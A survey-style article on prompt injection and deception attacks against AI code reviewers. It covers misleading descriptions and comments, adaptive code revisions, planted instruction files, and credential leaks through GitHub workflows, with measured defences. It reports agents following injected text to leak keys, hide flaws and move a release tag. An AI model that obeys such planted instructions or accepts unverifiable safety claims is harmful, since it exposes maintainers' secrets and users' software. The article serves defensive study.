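| Another program requires this change | Below 35% for the weaker models |
| The change improves security | Above 50% even for the weaker models |
| The matter is urgent or distressing | 10% for Grok Code Fast, 80% for DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| A long list of harmless edits, most of them absent from the diff | 15% for Grok Code Fast |
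| An explanation in dense, unfamiliar jargon | 30–40% for Grok Code Fast and Kimi K2.5, above 90% for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 did best on every type of vulnerability. Opus 4.7 called the pull request an attempt at deception in about a quarter of its reviews. GPT-5.5 almost never did, but it investigated more thoroughly than the others and rejected many descriptions that didn't match the code.

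Melo and colleagues found that the most effective claims were those the reviewer couldn't check. If a description mentions new tests, a model can look for them in the diff, and GPT-5.4-nano often rejected pull requests because the tests were missing. But a model can't verify a claim that the change was approved elsewhere. GLM-5 approved changes because of such claims, yet it rejected the same code more than 80% of the time when the description was different.

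Some claims, such as that a deleted check was redundant, depended on other parts of the repository. The agents could have searched for the other check, but the weaker ones often repeated the author's explanation and approved the change. Access to the repository therefore protects a reviewer only if the reviewer uses it to test the author's claims.

Melo and colleagues recommend that a reviewer first list the author's claims and then test each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. This seems sensible, especially if the reviewer gives no weight to a claim it can't test.

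The benchmark doesn't show how much a misleading description lowers the rejection rate overall, because it has no version in which the reviewer sees the diff alone. All 15 kinds of description are written to support the change in some way, so the results only compare misleading descriptions with each other.

### Comments inside the code

Code comments can make the same claims, and a reviewer in the diff tier normally reads them with the code. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that misleading comments almost always defeated the detectors it tested, but *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no significant effect in any of eight models.

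| | Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Thornton |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 125 newly written C and C++ functions that can crash by using an empty memory address | 100 short samples in Python, JavaScript and Java, with many kinds of vulnerability |
| Reviewers | Four specialised detectors, built on small or older models such as GPT-4o | Eight general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 |
| Attacker | Reads the detector's reasoning and rewrites the comment | Writes each comment once |
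| Result | Comments hid 91–100% of the vulnerabilities that each detector had found | Detection rates moved by five percentage points or less, in both directions |

The main difference is that Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could adapt. They also tried a fixed comment, which said only that the address wasn't empty. It hid about 9% of the vulnerabilities overall, and between 2.6% and 17.3% depending on the detector. A short note written in response to the detector's reasoning hid 32% on the first attempt. The full attack used ten styles of comment and revised each up to five times, so it could make up to 60 attempts on each vulnerability and needed only one to succeed.

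The most effective style of comment was a false step-by-step security analysis, and the second most effective was false results from analysis tools. Like the descriptions, these comments refer to evidence that the detector can't see. False test results were less effective than a plain note, perhaps because it is well known that passing tests can miss a bug.

Thornton's samples were also easier. Each had 15–60 lines and a vulnerability that ordinary scanners can detect, and the commercial models found 89–96% of the vulnerabilities when the code had no comments. A comment has little room to mislead a model about an obvious mistake. The scoring may also have hidden some successful attacks, because it counted any response with the right keyword as a detection, even if the model had copied the word from the comment. Thornton checked 14 responses to the more elaborate comments and found one such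 case.

The two studies are therefore compatible. A comment written in advance seldom misleads a model, but one tuned to the detector's reasoning can mislead a weak detector almost every time. Stronger reviewers seem to resist even tuned comments. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attack succeeded on two of 159 vulnerabilities against an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, and on two against one based on GPT-5.5. These agents could run the code, and the attacker had at most five attempts.

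In Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026), models detected malicious code only 53% of the time when misleading comments made up less than 1% of a file. In files over 3 MB, they detected 12–18% of it, whatever the comments said. Comments are more likely to make up less than 1% of a file when the file is large, so file size may partly explain the first result. A pipeline can handle the low detection rate in very large files by reporting them as unreviewed.

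Products also differ in how they treat comments that claim code is safe. Evron found that OpenAI's Codex Security and Capital One's VulnHunter have rules against accepting an author's comment as proof of safety. Review instructions from the security firm Trail of Bits count certain safety comments as a reason to dismiss or downgrade a finding, if the model judges the comment true. In a small test of another scanner, RepoAudit, a planted comment removed a real finding in one of three runs.

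### Removing comments, and what it costs

Deleting the comments before the model reads the code is an obvious defence, and Thornton's results don't show that it does much harm. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when a script removed the misleading comments. But DeepSeek's rate was also 89% on code that never had comments, and by Thornton's own test the drop could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 detected slightly more with the comments removed, although the mix of samples may have been easier.

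Removing comments could still do more harm in real projects, where comments explain things that short samples don't need explained. A comment may record that a caller must hold a lock, or that an odd-looking line works around a bug elsewhere. Without such comments, a reviewer may overlook a missing lock or mistake the workaround for a bug. Wu and Nita-Rotaru decided against removing all comments because earlier studies had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities, so they tested less drastic defences. The table shows the share of detected vulnerabilities that the attacker could still hide.

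| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100% |
| A warning in the prompt not to trust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| A separate first analysis without comments | 49.6% | 0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |
| A filter that removes claims the code can't confirm | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

The warning did little to help three of the four detectors. The models often repeated that they shouldn't trust the comment and then used its claim anyway. In Thornton's test, a similar warning cut the misses caused by misleading comments from 14 to four, but those comments couldn't be changed in response to it.

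The filter's results in the last row aren't comparable with the others, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru ran the filter only on comments the attacker had already written and didn't let the attacker revise them to get past it. The filter is also a language model that reads the attacker's text, so a determined attacker would probably do better than 3%.

The separate analysis failed on VulTrial because later stages could overrule it. VulTrial has several models debate each finding, and the one defending the code repeated the false comment and often won. A safer design doesn't let later stages delete findings. Thornton tested this by reviewing the code once with comments and once without, and keeping every finding from either review. A comment therefore couldn't remove a finding that the model made without seeing it. Detection rose to 96.1%, at twice the cost. The method may also keep more false alarms,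 which Thornton didn't measure.

A script that removes comments should use a parser for the language, because a simple search for comment markers can delete parts of the program. Even with a parser, removing comments leaves names and text strings, which can also carry a short message. The reviewer's own tools also need to distinguish comments from code. In one of Alexopoulos and colleagues' cases, CodeRabbit searched a file for the function that makes text safe to display. It found the function's name in a comment and cleared the change, although the code still displayed the text without that protection.

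### Revising the code to satisfy the reviewer

Even if the reviewer sees none of the author's text except the code, the author can respond to a rejection by changing that code. Gong and colleagues tested this with 159 past vulnerabilities from 132 projects. An attacking agent submitted a vulnerable pull request, read the review and revised the code, for up to five reviews in total. In each revision, it tried to fix what the reviewer had complained about while keeping the vulnerability exploitable. An attack counted as a success only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked against it.

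One case closely resembles the file-server example. The package `send` serves files over the web, and its vulnerable version had a path check that let requests reach neighbouring folders. The reviewer noticed this, and the attacker added a correct folder check. The reviewer then ran some hostile requests, saw that the server blocked them and approved the change. But the server still followed symbolic links, which are files that point to another location, so a link inside the folder could expose a file outside it. In the file-server example, `server.py` resolves such links before its check, so it doesn't have this second vulnerability.

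The attacker succeeded on 20.8% of the vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5 and 15.7% against GPT-5.5 when it changed only the code. Gong and colleagues then let the attacker change the text as well, with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

| What the attacker could change | Successes, of 159 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 33 | 20.8% |
| Code, title and description | 41 | 25.8% |
| Code and replies to the reviewer | 36 | 22.6% |
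| All of these | 70 | 44.0% |

Neither the description nor the replies alone made a significant difference, but together they more than doubled the attacks' success rate. In one successful attack, the attacker repaired half of a flaw and claimed that the repair covered the other half too. The reviewer accepted this without tracing the code. When the attacker couldn't edit the text, the reviewer found the unprotected half.

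Whether the attacker succeeded on a given vulnerability depended a lot on luck. With replies added, it succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities where it had previously failed, but failed on 16 of the 33 where it had previously succeeded, although it could still do everything it had done before. The small differences in the table therefore mean little. The jump to 44.0% with full access is too large to attribute to luck, since the 95% confidence intervals are 15–28% for code alone and 37–52% for full access.

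More detailed reviews also helped the attacker. It succeeded on 11.9% of the vulnerabilities when it learned only that the reviewer had rejected the change, 15.7% when it also learned the location of the problem, and 20.8% when it received a full explanation. Gong and colleagues suggest withholding the details once a security problem appears. This would make repairs harder for honest contributors and wouldn't stop an attacker who can get full reviews from a private copy of the pipeline.

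### Defences against revised code

Gong and colleagues tried five defences on the 33 attacks that had succeeded through code changes alone. The attacker could again adapt over five reviews. The costs cover all 33 cases, for which the ordinary reviewer cost $12.

| Defence | Attacks caught, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the change removes the root cause of the vulnerability | 23 | $52 |
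| Review the whole diff again each time | 22 | $53 |
| Run static analysis and block approval until confirmed findings are resolved | 20 | $50 |
| Use a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the ordinary instructions | 18 | $96 |
| Run a known exploit before approval | 29 | $73 |

The root-cause check cost about $1.60 per pull request, compared with about 36 cents for an ordinary review, but that is still cheap for a change to sensitive code. The attack works because a reviewer treats the code as safe once the problem it reported appears fixed, and the check addresses that weakness. The check can still fail if the model picks the wrong cause. In one case, the reviewer checked whether an attacker could modify shared objects, but the actual flaw was a function that could call itself until the program crashed.

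These counts probably overstate the benefit. The test included only attacks that had got past the ordinary reviewer, and some of those had succeeded partly by luck. A second ordinary review would probably have caught some of them too, but Gong and colleagues didn't run one for comparison. The gap between 20 and 23 is too small to rank the static scan below the root-cause check.

None of the defences rejected the real fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities. But a correct security fix is an easy case for a reviewer looking for that flaw, so the test doesn't show how many false alarms the defences would raise on ordinary pull requests.

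The reviewer with the exploit caught the most attacks, but most reviewers don't have one. A project can get some of the same protection by writing a test with every security fix, which will fail if a later change brings the vulnerability back. Some attacks would still get through. The reviewer with the exploit missed four, partly because the exploit didn't cover every way to reach the flaw.

### Why did the description attack do worse on newer reviewers?

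Gong and colleagues also ran their own version of the tailored-description attack on the 159 vulnerabilities. It succeeded 13 times (8.2%) against Sonnet 5 and twice (1.3%) against GPT-5.5. The original attack succeeded in 32 of 33 cases, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Alexopoulos and colleagues | Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Claude Code with Claude 4.5 models; CodeRabbit | Claude Code with Sonnet 5; Codex with GPT-5.5 |
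| Text the attacker could change | Description, commit messages, code comments | Title and description |
| Could the reviewer run the code? | Not in the Claude Code tests | Yes |
| Maximum number of reviews | 11 | 5 |
| Earlier rejections | The final reviewer never sees them | They stay visible on the pull request |

The number of reviews explains little of the gap for Claude Code, because all 17 original attacks on it succeeded within the first five reviews. The narrower choice of text probably matters more, at least for products like CodeRabbit, where hiding only the description stopped just four of 15 attacks.

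The visible rejections may be the most important difference for judging the real risk. In Gong and colleagues' test, the reviewer could read its earlier objections and see that the code hadn't changed, which is a good reason to reject the pull request again. An attacker who practises on a private copy leaves no such record, so the rates of 8.2% and 1.3% may underestimate how often a patient attacker would succeed.

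The newer reviewers are probably also harder to persuade. GPT-5.5 did well against misleading descriptions in Melo and colleagues' test, and a reviewer that can run code can test the claims it reads. Gong and colleagues' version of that attack, with up to five fixed descriptions for each vulnerability, succeeded on 4.4% of the vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5 and 1.3% against GPT-5.5. The two experiments also used different vulnerabilities, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

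The original result is the better guide for a project whose model is older, cheaper or unable to run the code. Persuasive text alone seems unlikely to get a known vulnerability approved by a current agent that can run the code. Combined with revised code, it remains a serious risk, with a 44.0% success rate against Sonnet 5.

### Can metadata make a review worse?

Adding the author's text to a diff can make a review worse. In 28 of Alexopoulos and colleagues' cases, the reviewer rejected a vulnerable change when the text was neutral or hidden but approved it when shown the attacker's text.

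Information other than false arguments about the code can also sway a model. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the same code with reassuring or alarming versions of each kind of information about it. The difference in detection rate between the two versions, as a percentage of the rate with neutral wording, averaged 33.2% for the wording of the task, 23.5% for the result of an earlier scan and 18.4% for the author's reputation.

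This information mostly changed how willing the models were to call code vulnerable, and didn't make them better at telling it from safe code. Across all the tests, each percentage-point increase in the detection rate came with an increase of about one point in the false-alarm rate. In one set of nine vulnerabilities that a GPT model flagged only after the author's reputation changed, it identified the real flaw in two.

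The task prompt, which the operator normally writes, had the largest effect. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the same in a separate test on whole files. When the prompt included a claim that a particular vulnerability was absent, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%. A contributor can't usually edit the prompt, but a maintainer who asks a reviewer to confirm that a change is safe may weaken the review even when there is no attacker.

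Thornton found that giving models a scanner's findings raised detection to 96.9%, the best result of any defence in that study. The test favoured this method, since scanners could detect every vulnerability in the test. But in Shahriar and colleagues' tests, telling a Claude model that an earlier scan had found the code safe lowered its detection rate by 12 percentage points. A pipeline should therefore give the model specific findings and leave out a general "passed", particularly if the contributor wrote it.

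Shahriar and colleagues also combined a forged author, a reassuring remark and invented scan results in one attack. It hid up to 97% of the vulnerabilities that a simulated reviewer had found, and telling the reviewer to ignore such information didn't stop it. The simulated reviewer was simpler than Claude Code or CodeRabbit, which may explain why fixed text worked so much better against it.

The commercial models were about one-sixth as sensitive to the author's reputation as the open ones. Still, even accurate contributor history could shift a verdict for reasons unrelated to the code. A pipeline can use that history to decide how much scrutiny a change gets, but leave it out of the prompt used to check the code for vulnerabilities. None of these studies tested line counts or file types.

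For an honest change, the description may still be worth reading, because the code can't show what the author meant to do. A pipeline could have the model review the code without the author's text, then read the text in a second step that can add findings but not remove any. This is close to Thornton's double review of comments, but nobody has tested it on descriptions against an attacker who adapts. It also wouldn't stop attacks that work through the code alone.

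## What do credentials, tools and repository files add to the risk?

A wrong verdict does harm only if the project merges the code, but an agent that can reach credentials or change the repository can do harm without a merge. This danger depends on what the model can do, which a team can choose separately from what the model sees. An agent in the tool-output tier with a command line and a powerful access token could do more damage than a model that reads the full diff but can only return text.

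### The lethal trifecta

In June 2025, the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to automated code review, where an attacker needs all three to steal data. The agent reads the attacker's untrusted text, looks up something private, and puts it where the attacker can read it.

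| Part of the trifecta | In a code review workflow |
|---|---|
| Private data | The workflow's access token, the key for the model provider, cloud credentials, other private repositories |
| Untrusted content | The pull request, including any instruction files it adds |
| Outward communication | Review comments, commits, public logs, web requests |

A reviewer for a public project has to read strangers' pull requests and post public comments, so of the three, private data is the one left to remove. That is difficult because the agent needs a key to call the model, and the key is often on the same machine.

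An agent can also leak private data other than keys. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents in response to repository events. An outsider could get the agent to reveal data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue (a bug report or request) in a public one.

Microsoft recommends a slightly broader rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Microsoft's researchers observed an attack that shows why changes belong on the list. Someone posted an issue that led an AI agent to open a pull request adding a hidden script to a project's documentation. If a maintainer had merged it, the script would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The agent didn't need to reveal a secret,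 so removing the keys wouldn't have prevented this. The target was a copy of a large project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice.

### Comment and Control, and two related cases

The security company Aikido published an early case, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, in December 2025. It reports that at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows that put outsiders' text into the prompt of an agent with privileged tools. Google's repository for Gemini CLI, its coding agent, had the same flaw. In a private copy of the repository with test credentials, Aikido got the agent to publish its keys in the text of an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

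In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed similar attacks on agents from three vendors in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026). Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University worked with Guan on the later cases. "Comment and control" plays on "command and control", the channel through which attackers normally direct hacked machines. In these attacks, the attacker needed no outside server because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen credentials. The table combines Guan's account with SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

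| Agent | Where the attacker wrote | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | A review comment and the workflow's log | $100; blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | A public comment | $1,337; added protective wording to the system prompt |
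| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | A commit in a pull request | $500; called the problem a known architectural limitation |

The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot. It also had to get past three protections GitHub had added around the agent. A filter removed credentials from the commands the agent ran, but other programs on the machine still held them. A scanner looked for credentials in the agent's commits, but it recognised them only in their usual format. A firewall blocked most websites, but it had to allow GitHub.

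Guan mainly criticizes the vendors for fixing the particular attack but leaving the agents with the same powers. Anthropic blocked a command that lists running programs, for example, but other commands can reveal the same information. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and allowing nothing else. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of the three vendors published a security advisory, so users of older versions may not have known about the risk.

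Microsoft's findings about the Claude Code action support Guan's point. The action ran shell commands in a sandbox with the keys removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could still read them. Two other safeguards against leaks, the model's tendency not to print credentials and GitHub's scanner, failed because the model wrote the key in a slightly altered form. Anthropic fixed this by blocking the tool from reading the system files involved.

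Anthropic warns in the instructions for *Claude Code Security Review* that the reviewer "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. Anthropic also advises maintainers to require approval before workflows run for any external contributor.

### Why GitHub withholds secrets from forks

Whether an outsider can carry out such an attack depends largely on which event starts the workflow. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* compares two similar triggers for pull requests.

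| For a pull request from a fork | `pull_request` | `pull_request_target` |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the workflow file | A trial merge that includes the contributor's changes | The project's default branch |
| Code that the workflow downloads by default | The same trial merge | The project's default branch |
| Workflow's access token | Read-only | Can have write access |
| Other secrets | Withheld | Available |

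A contributor can rewrite the workflow that runs on `pull_request`. If that workflow had access to secrets, anyone with an account could open a pull request whose workflow printed them. GitHub (2021) says it withholds secrets and limits the token to protect against malicious users.

The `pull_request_target` trigger runs only the maintainers' version of the workflow, so GitHub can give it secrets. This is useful for jobs such as adding labels to outsiders' pull requests. It becomes dangerous when a maintainer changes the workflow to download the contributor's code and a later step runs that code, for example to test it. Several software supply chain attacks have exploited this mistake, known as a "pwn request".

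GitHub's rule for this trigger is that a workflow may inspect the contributor's code as data but must never execute it. That distinction is less clear with an AI reviewer, because an agent may act on a text file it reads, whereas an ordinary script can download the file without changing what it does next. If the agent automatically loads instruction files, downloading the contributor's branch may be enough to change its behavior.

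GitHub has recently made the mistake harder to make. In June 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that version 7 of `actions/checkout`, the standard download step, refuses common forms of the pattern by default, and that older supported versions would do the same from July. It also plans to block `pull_request_target` in many public repositories from 2 December 2026 unless their maintainers explicitly allow it.

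These protections don't cover issues and comments, which don't come from forks. A workflow that responds to them can have full access to secrets, which is probably why many of the known attacks use issues. GitHub's Agentic Workflows block pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Fork Support*, but Levi's attack needed only an issue.

Maintainers can also remove the vendors' limits on who can start an agent. Daelman found that when a project let anyone start the Claude Code action, an attacker could almost always obtain a privileged token. OpenAI's Codex action was vulnerable only if the maintainers had weakened two settings.

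### Attacks on live workflows

Single disclosures show that an attack is possible but not which designs resist it. Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to test this on real workflows. For each run, the software creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack and lets GitHub run the workflow as usual. It then checks through GitHub's interface whether a secret has leaked, and deletes the repository. When the attack was meant to make the reviewer miss a flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked the model's decision.

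Researchers tested 11 attacks on five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Not every attack applied to every workflow, which left 23 combinations. In 15 of them, the attack succeeded with at least one model.

| Aim of the attack | Successful combinations |
|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 5 of 10 |
| Make the reviewer miss a flaw | 5 of 6 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 1 of 3 |
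| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 of 4 |

Live tests matter because the outcome often depends on the machine as well as the model. Isbarov and colleagues compared their results with those from three simulators that imitate an agent's tools. Of 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best simulator, AgentDojo, missed ten and the other two missed all 14. The simulators didn't reproduce details such as the access token that the download step leaves on disk. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that the real environment blocked.

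### Instruction files succeed where descriptions fail

GitInject's most important comparison is between two places an attacker can write. In the first kind of attack, the attacker put text in a pull request description or an issue body. In the second, the pull request added an instruction file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex or `GEMINI.md` for Gemini CLI. The workflow downloaded the contributor's branch, and the agent loaded the file as project guidance before starting the review.

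The table shows how many attacks worked on each model, leaving out the billing attack.

| Model | Description or issue | Instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
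| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a description or issue, but seven followed both instruction files. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both kinds of instruction. These results suggest that developers have trained models to distrust a pull request's text, while the software around the model still presents an instruction file as trustworthy. The model has no reliable way to tell when a stranger wrote the file.

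One of the instruction files was designed to hide a flaw rather than steal anything. The pull request added a security check with a subtle weakness, and the file told the reviewer to ignore that type of code because another team handled it. Claude found the weakness when the file was absent but reported only unrelated problems when it was present.

Isbarov and colleagues had a model rephrase two attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ten times each. Every version in an instruction file still worked, and every version in a description still failed. The two instruction-file attacks also worked on two other platforms, GitLab and Hugging Face. On Hugging Face, the description version stole the access token in all five runs, though it failed on the other platforms. The agent there may give a description the same authority as an instruction file, but the researchers didn't confirm this.

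Some newer models are still vulnerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most capable Gemini model in the test and still followed both files. Each model faced only two attacks of this kind, and an attack that failed in all five runs could still have a success rate of up to 43% per run. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that text spread through a library's source code led agents with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to run an attacker's code without any instruction file.

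The results also don't fully match the attacker that Isbarov and colleagues describe, an outsider who sends a pull request from a fork. They switched Gemini's workflow to `pull_request_target` because it wouldn't otherwise have received its key, but left the Claude and Codex workflows on `pull_request`. Under GitHub's rules, those two workflows wouldn't have received a key to call the model if the pull request had come from a fork. The Claude and Codex results therefore seem to apply to an attacker who can push a branch to the repository itself, such as someone using a colleague's stolen account. An outsider would need a project that had also exposed its secrets.

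Copilot's reviewer wasn't part of the study, but it too now takes its instruction files from the contributor's branch.

### Instructions in a test log

Isbarov and colleagues also describe an attack through a test log, direct evidence that instructions can reach a model through tool output. The workflow gave Claude the log of failed tests and asked it to repair the code. A pull request added a failing test with instructions in its error message. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, Claude followed them and moved the label of a published release to unreviewed code. Anyone who then downloaded the release by its label would have received the unreviewed code.

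This workflow was unusually exposed because its prompt included an instruction for Claude to carry out any deployment steps in the log. The attack also failed from an outsider's fork. The workflow checks a list of related pull requests before it starts, and GitHub leaves that list empty for forks, so Claude never ran. Isbarov and colleagues therefore dropped the attack from their main results, but someone with permission to push a branch could still use it.

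### What each defence stops

Isbarov and colleagues tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through a pull request. They also gave each protected reviewer five ordinary tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or a gap in the tests, to see whether the defence made it worse at them.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still worked, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
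| Don't save the access token on disk | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove `.md` files from the downloaded code | 4 | 3 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 | 9 |
| The first three defences together | 4 | 2 |
| The first three, plus the limit to trusted authors | 3 | 0 |

The first defence, and the easiest to recommend, is to set `persist-credentials: false` on the download step. By default, that step leaves the workflow's access token in a file that the agent can read. The setting prevents this, and it stopped three attacks without affecting any ordinary task. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the model provider's key.

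Restricting the tools stopped all the credential theft in the test, because those attacks used shell commands. It also blocked the one ordinary task that needed the shell. The five remaining attacks were four that hid a flaw and one that increased the bill.

Removing `.md` files looks very effective partly because six of the nine attacks used one. A project that faces a different mix of attacks may benefit less. The defence also removes documentation that a reviewer may need to check, and it covers only one file type. Gemini CLI can load commands from TOML files, and the Claude Code action supports custom tools written in Python or TypeScript. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test these files, but an `.md` filter would let them through. The list of files to block grows whenever a vendor adds a new way to configure its agent.

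Limiting reviews to trusted authors stops every attack in the test because outsiders' work is never reviewed. That may suit a company, but a public project probably wanted those reviews. The limit also doesn't protect against a malicious instruction file that someone has already merged.

All nine attacks still worked when the agent had advisory-only permissions, because none of them depended on the agent merging anything. The agent could still leak a key, miss a flaw or spend money. Keeping the final decision with a person is standard advice, and it does stop the agent from merging harmful code by itself, a benefit this count doesn't reflect.

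Two attacks still worked against the first three defences combined. One used the description to make the reviewer overlook a flaw, and had worked only on GPT-4o-mini and the two Gemini Flash models, so a team with a stronger model may be better protected than the table suggests. The other, the billing attack, worked even on Claude Opus 4.7. It uses a very long description to make the agent write a very long answer. Each of these pull requests cost the owner about $1.11, or $0.32 if the model refused. A script can limit the cost by checking the description's length before it calls the model.

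Isbarov and colleagues didn't include human approval in the table because they studied fully automated review. No attack can succeed if a maintainer refuses to start the workflow, but once the maintainer approves it, the agent reads the same text with the same powers as it would without the approval step. Approval therefore helps only if the maintainer checks the pull request first, especially for new or changed instruction files.

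### Does Clouatre's tool-output workflow run for outsiders?

As published, the example workflow for Clouatre's tool-output tier can't produce a summary for a pull request from a fork of a public repository. It uses the `pull_request` trigger and takes its key for Google's model from the repository's secrets, which GitHub withholds in this case. Ruff can still check the code, but Goose can't call the model without the key. The examples for the other two tiers have the same problem because they use the same trigger and key.

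The tool-output workflow works only when a project member pushes a branch to the repository itself. Clouatre designed this tier for strangers' code, but it runs only for people the project already trusts.

A maintainer who notices the failure might switch the trigger to `pull_request_target`. The table shows what would happen to a fork's pull request.

| Version of the workflow | Does the model get its key? | Whose code does Ruff check? | Whose instruction files are present? |
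|---|---|---|---|
| As published | No | The contributor's | The contributor's |
| With `pull_request_target` | Yes | The maintainers' | The maintainers' |
| With `pull_request_target`, set to download the contributor's branch | Yes | The contributor's | The contributor's |

The second version is safe from the contributor but useless for review, because Ruff checks the code as it was before the change. In the file-server example, the old code still uses `Path`, so Ruff wouldn't report the unused import. The model would summarise a report that doesn't cover the pull request's changes, and a maintainer might not notice.

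The third version does what Clouatre intended, but it puts a secret key and an untrusted contributor's files on the same machine. Ruff reads the code without running it, so this isn't a classic pwn request. Goose is the greater concern because it is an agent working in a folder the contributor controls.

GitHub's new protection would block the third version only after an update. Clouatre's examples pin the download step to version 6.0.2 by its commit identifier. This is good practice because an attacker who takes over an action can't change a pinned copy. But TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* notes that workflows pinned this way didn't receive the protection automatically. To get it, a maintainer has to pin a newer release.

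Clouatre's examples for the metadata and diff tiers may not work as written. They compare the change with the main branch, but they leave the download step at its default of fetching a single commit, so the main branch may be missing. Anthropic's example for its own reviewer sets the step to fetch two commits. A team that copies Clouatre's examples should check that the comparison works.

### Does Goose read files outside the prompt?

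Goose probably shows the model more than what the workflow puts in the prompt, contrary to what the tool-output tier assumes. According to its documentation, Goose looks by default for files named `AGENTS.md` and `.goosehints`, from its starting folder up to the top of the repository. It includes their contents in every request as part of the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions to the model.

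Clouatre's workflow starts Goose in the folder with the downloaded code, which under `pull_request` includes the contributor's changes. A contributor who adds or edits `AGENTS.md` could therefore write directly into the model's instructions, in the tier with a stated injection risk of "none". Clouatre recommends adding an `AGENTS.md` file to the repository to give the model context about the project, which is reasonable for a team's own branches but makes an edit to the file look normal.

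A hint file can also name another file, and Goose then includes that file's contents automatically. A contributor could use this to show the model source code, a long document or anything else in the repository. If Goose opens files in a subfolder, it can load that folder's hint files too. In the file-server example, the workflow is supposed to give the model one finding about an unused import. If the contributor adds a hint file, the model might also receive several pages they wrote about why the new path check is safe.

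Goose uses hint files only if its Developer extension is on. The example workflows don't switch the extension on or off, so whether Goose uses the files depends on how the installation step configures it. A team can test this by adding a harmless instruction to `AGENTS.md` on a trial branch, such as a request to end the summary with a certain word.

If the extension is on, the workflow has all three parts of the trifecta even in the lowest tier. The key for Google's model is the private data, the hint file is the untrusted content, and the summary or the log is the way out. The workflow's access token is read-only, so the agent couldn't use it to change the repository. Clouatre's human gate doesn't protect the key, because the person reads the report after the model has run. By then, anyone who can open the log or download the summary may have the key.

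GitInject didn't include Goose, so nobody has measured how often this attack would work. But the design closely resembles the designs that failed, and Google's models followed every instruction file in that study.

The fix is simple, because a model that summarises linter findings doesn't need any tools. Running Goose without the Developer extension turns off the hint files and should also remove the agent's command line. A team that still needs the extension can start Goose in an empty folder outside the repository, where Goose wouldn't find the contributor's hint files. An agent with a command line could still open the downloaded code from there, so the workflow should delete that code before Goose starts or run Goose in a separate job. A short script that sends the findings to the model and saves the answer would do the same work without an agent.

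## How should a pipeline choose and combine the tiers?

A project can use different tiers for different pull requests. It can choose what the model reads based on who sent the change, or start with a limited review and run a deeper one only when the change looks risky. It can also let the model read the code but leave every action to a separate step, which removes much of the danger from credentials and tools.

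### Matching the tier to the contributor

Clouatre's advice to use the tool-output tier for outsiders' code limits prompt injection, but it means the code that most needs checking gets the weakest review. In the file-server example, the newcomer's change would get a summary of one unused import, while the same change from a trusted colleague would get a review that could find the security hole. The maintainers would still have to read the newcomer's diff themselves.

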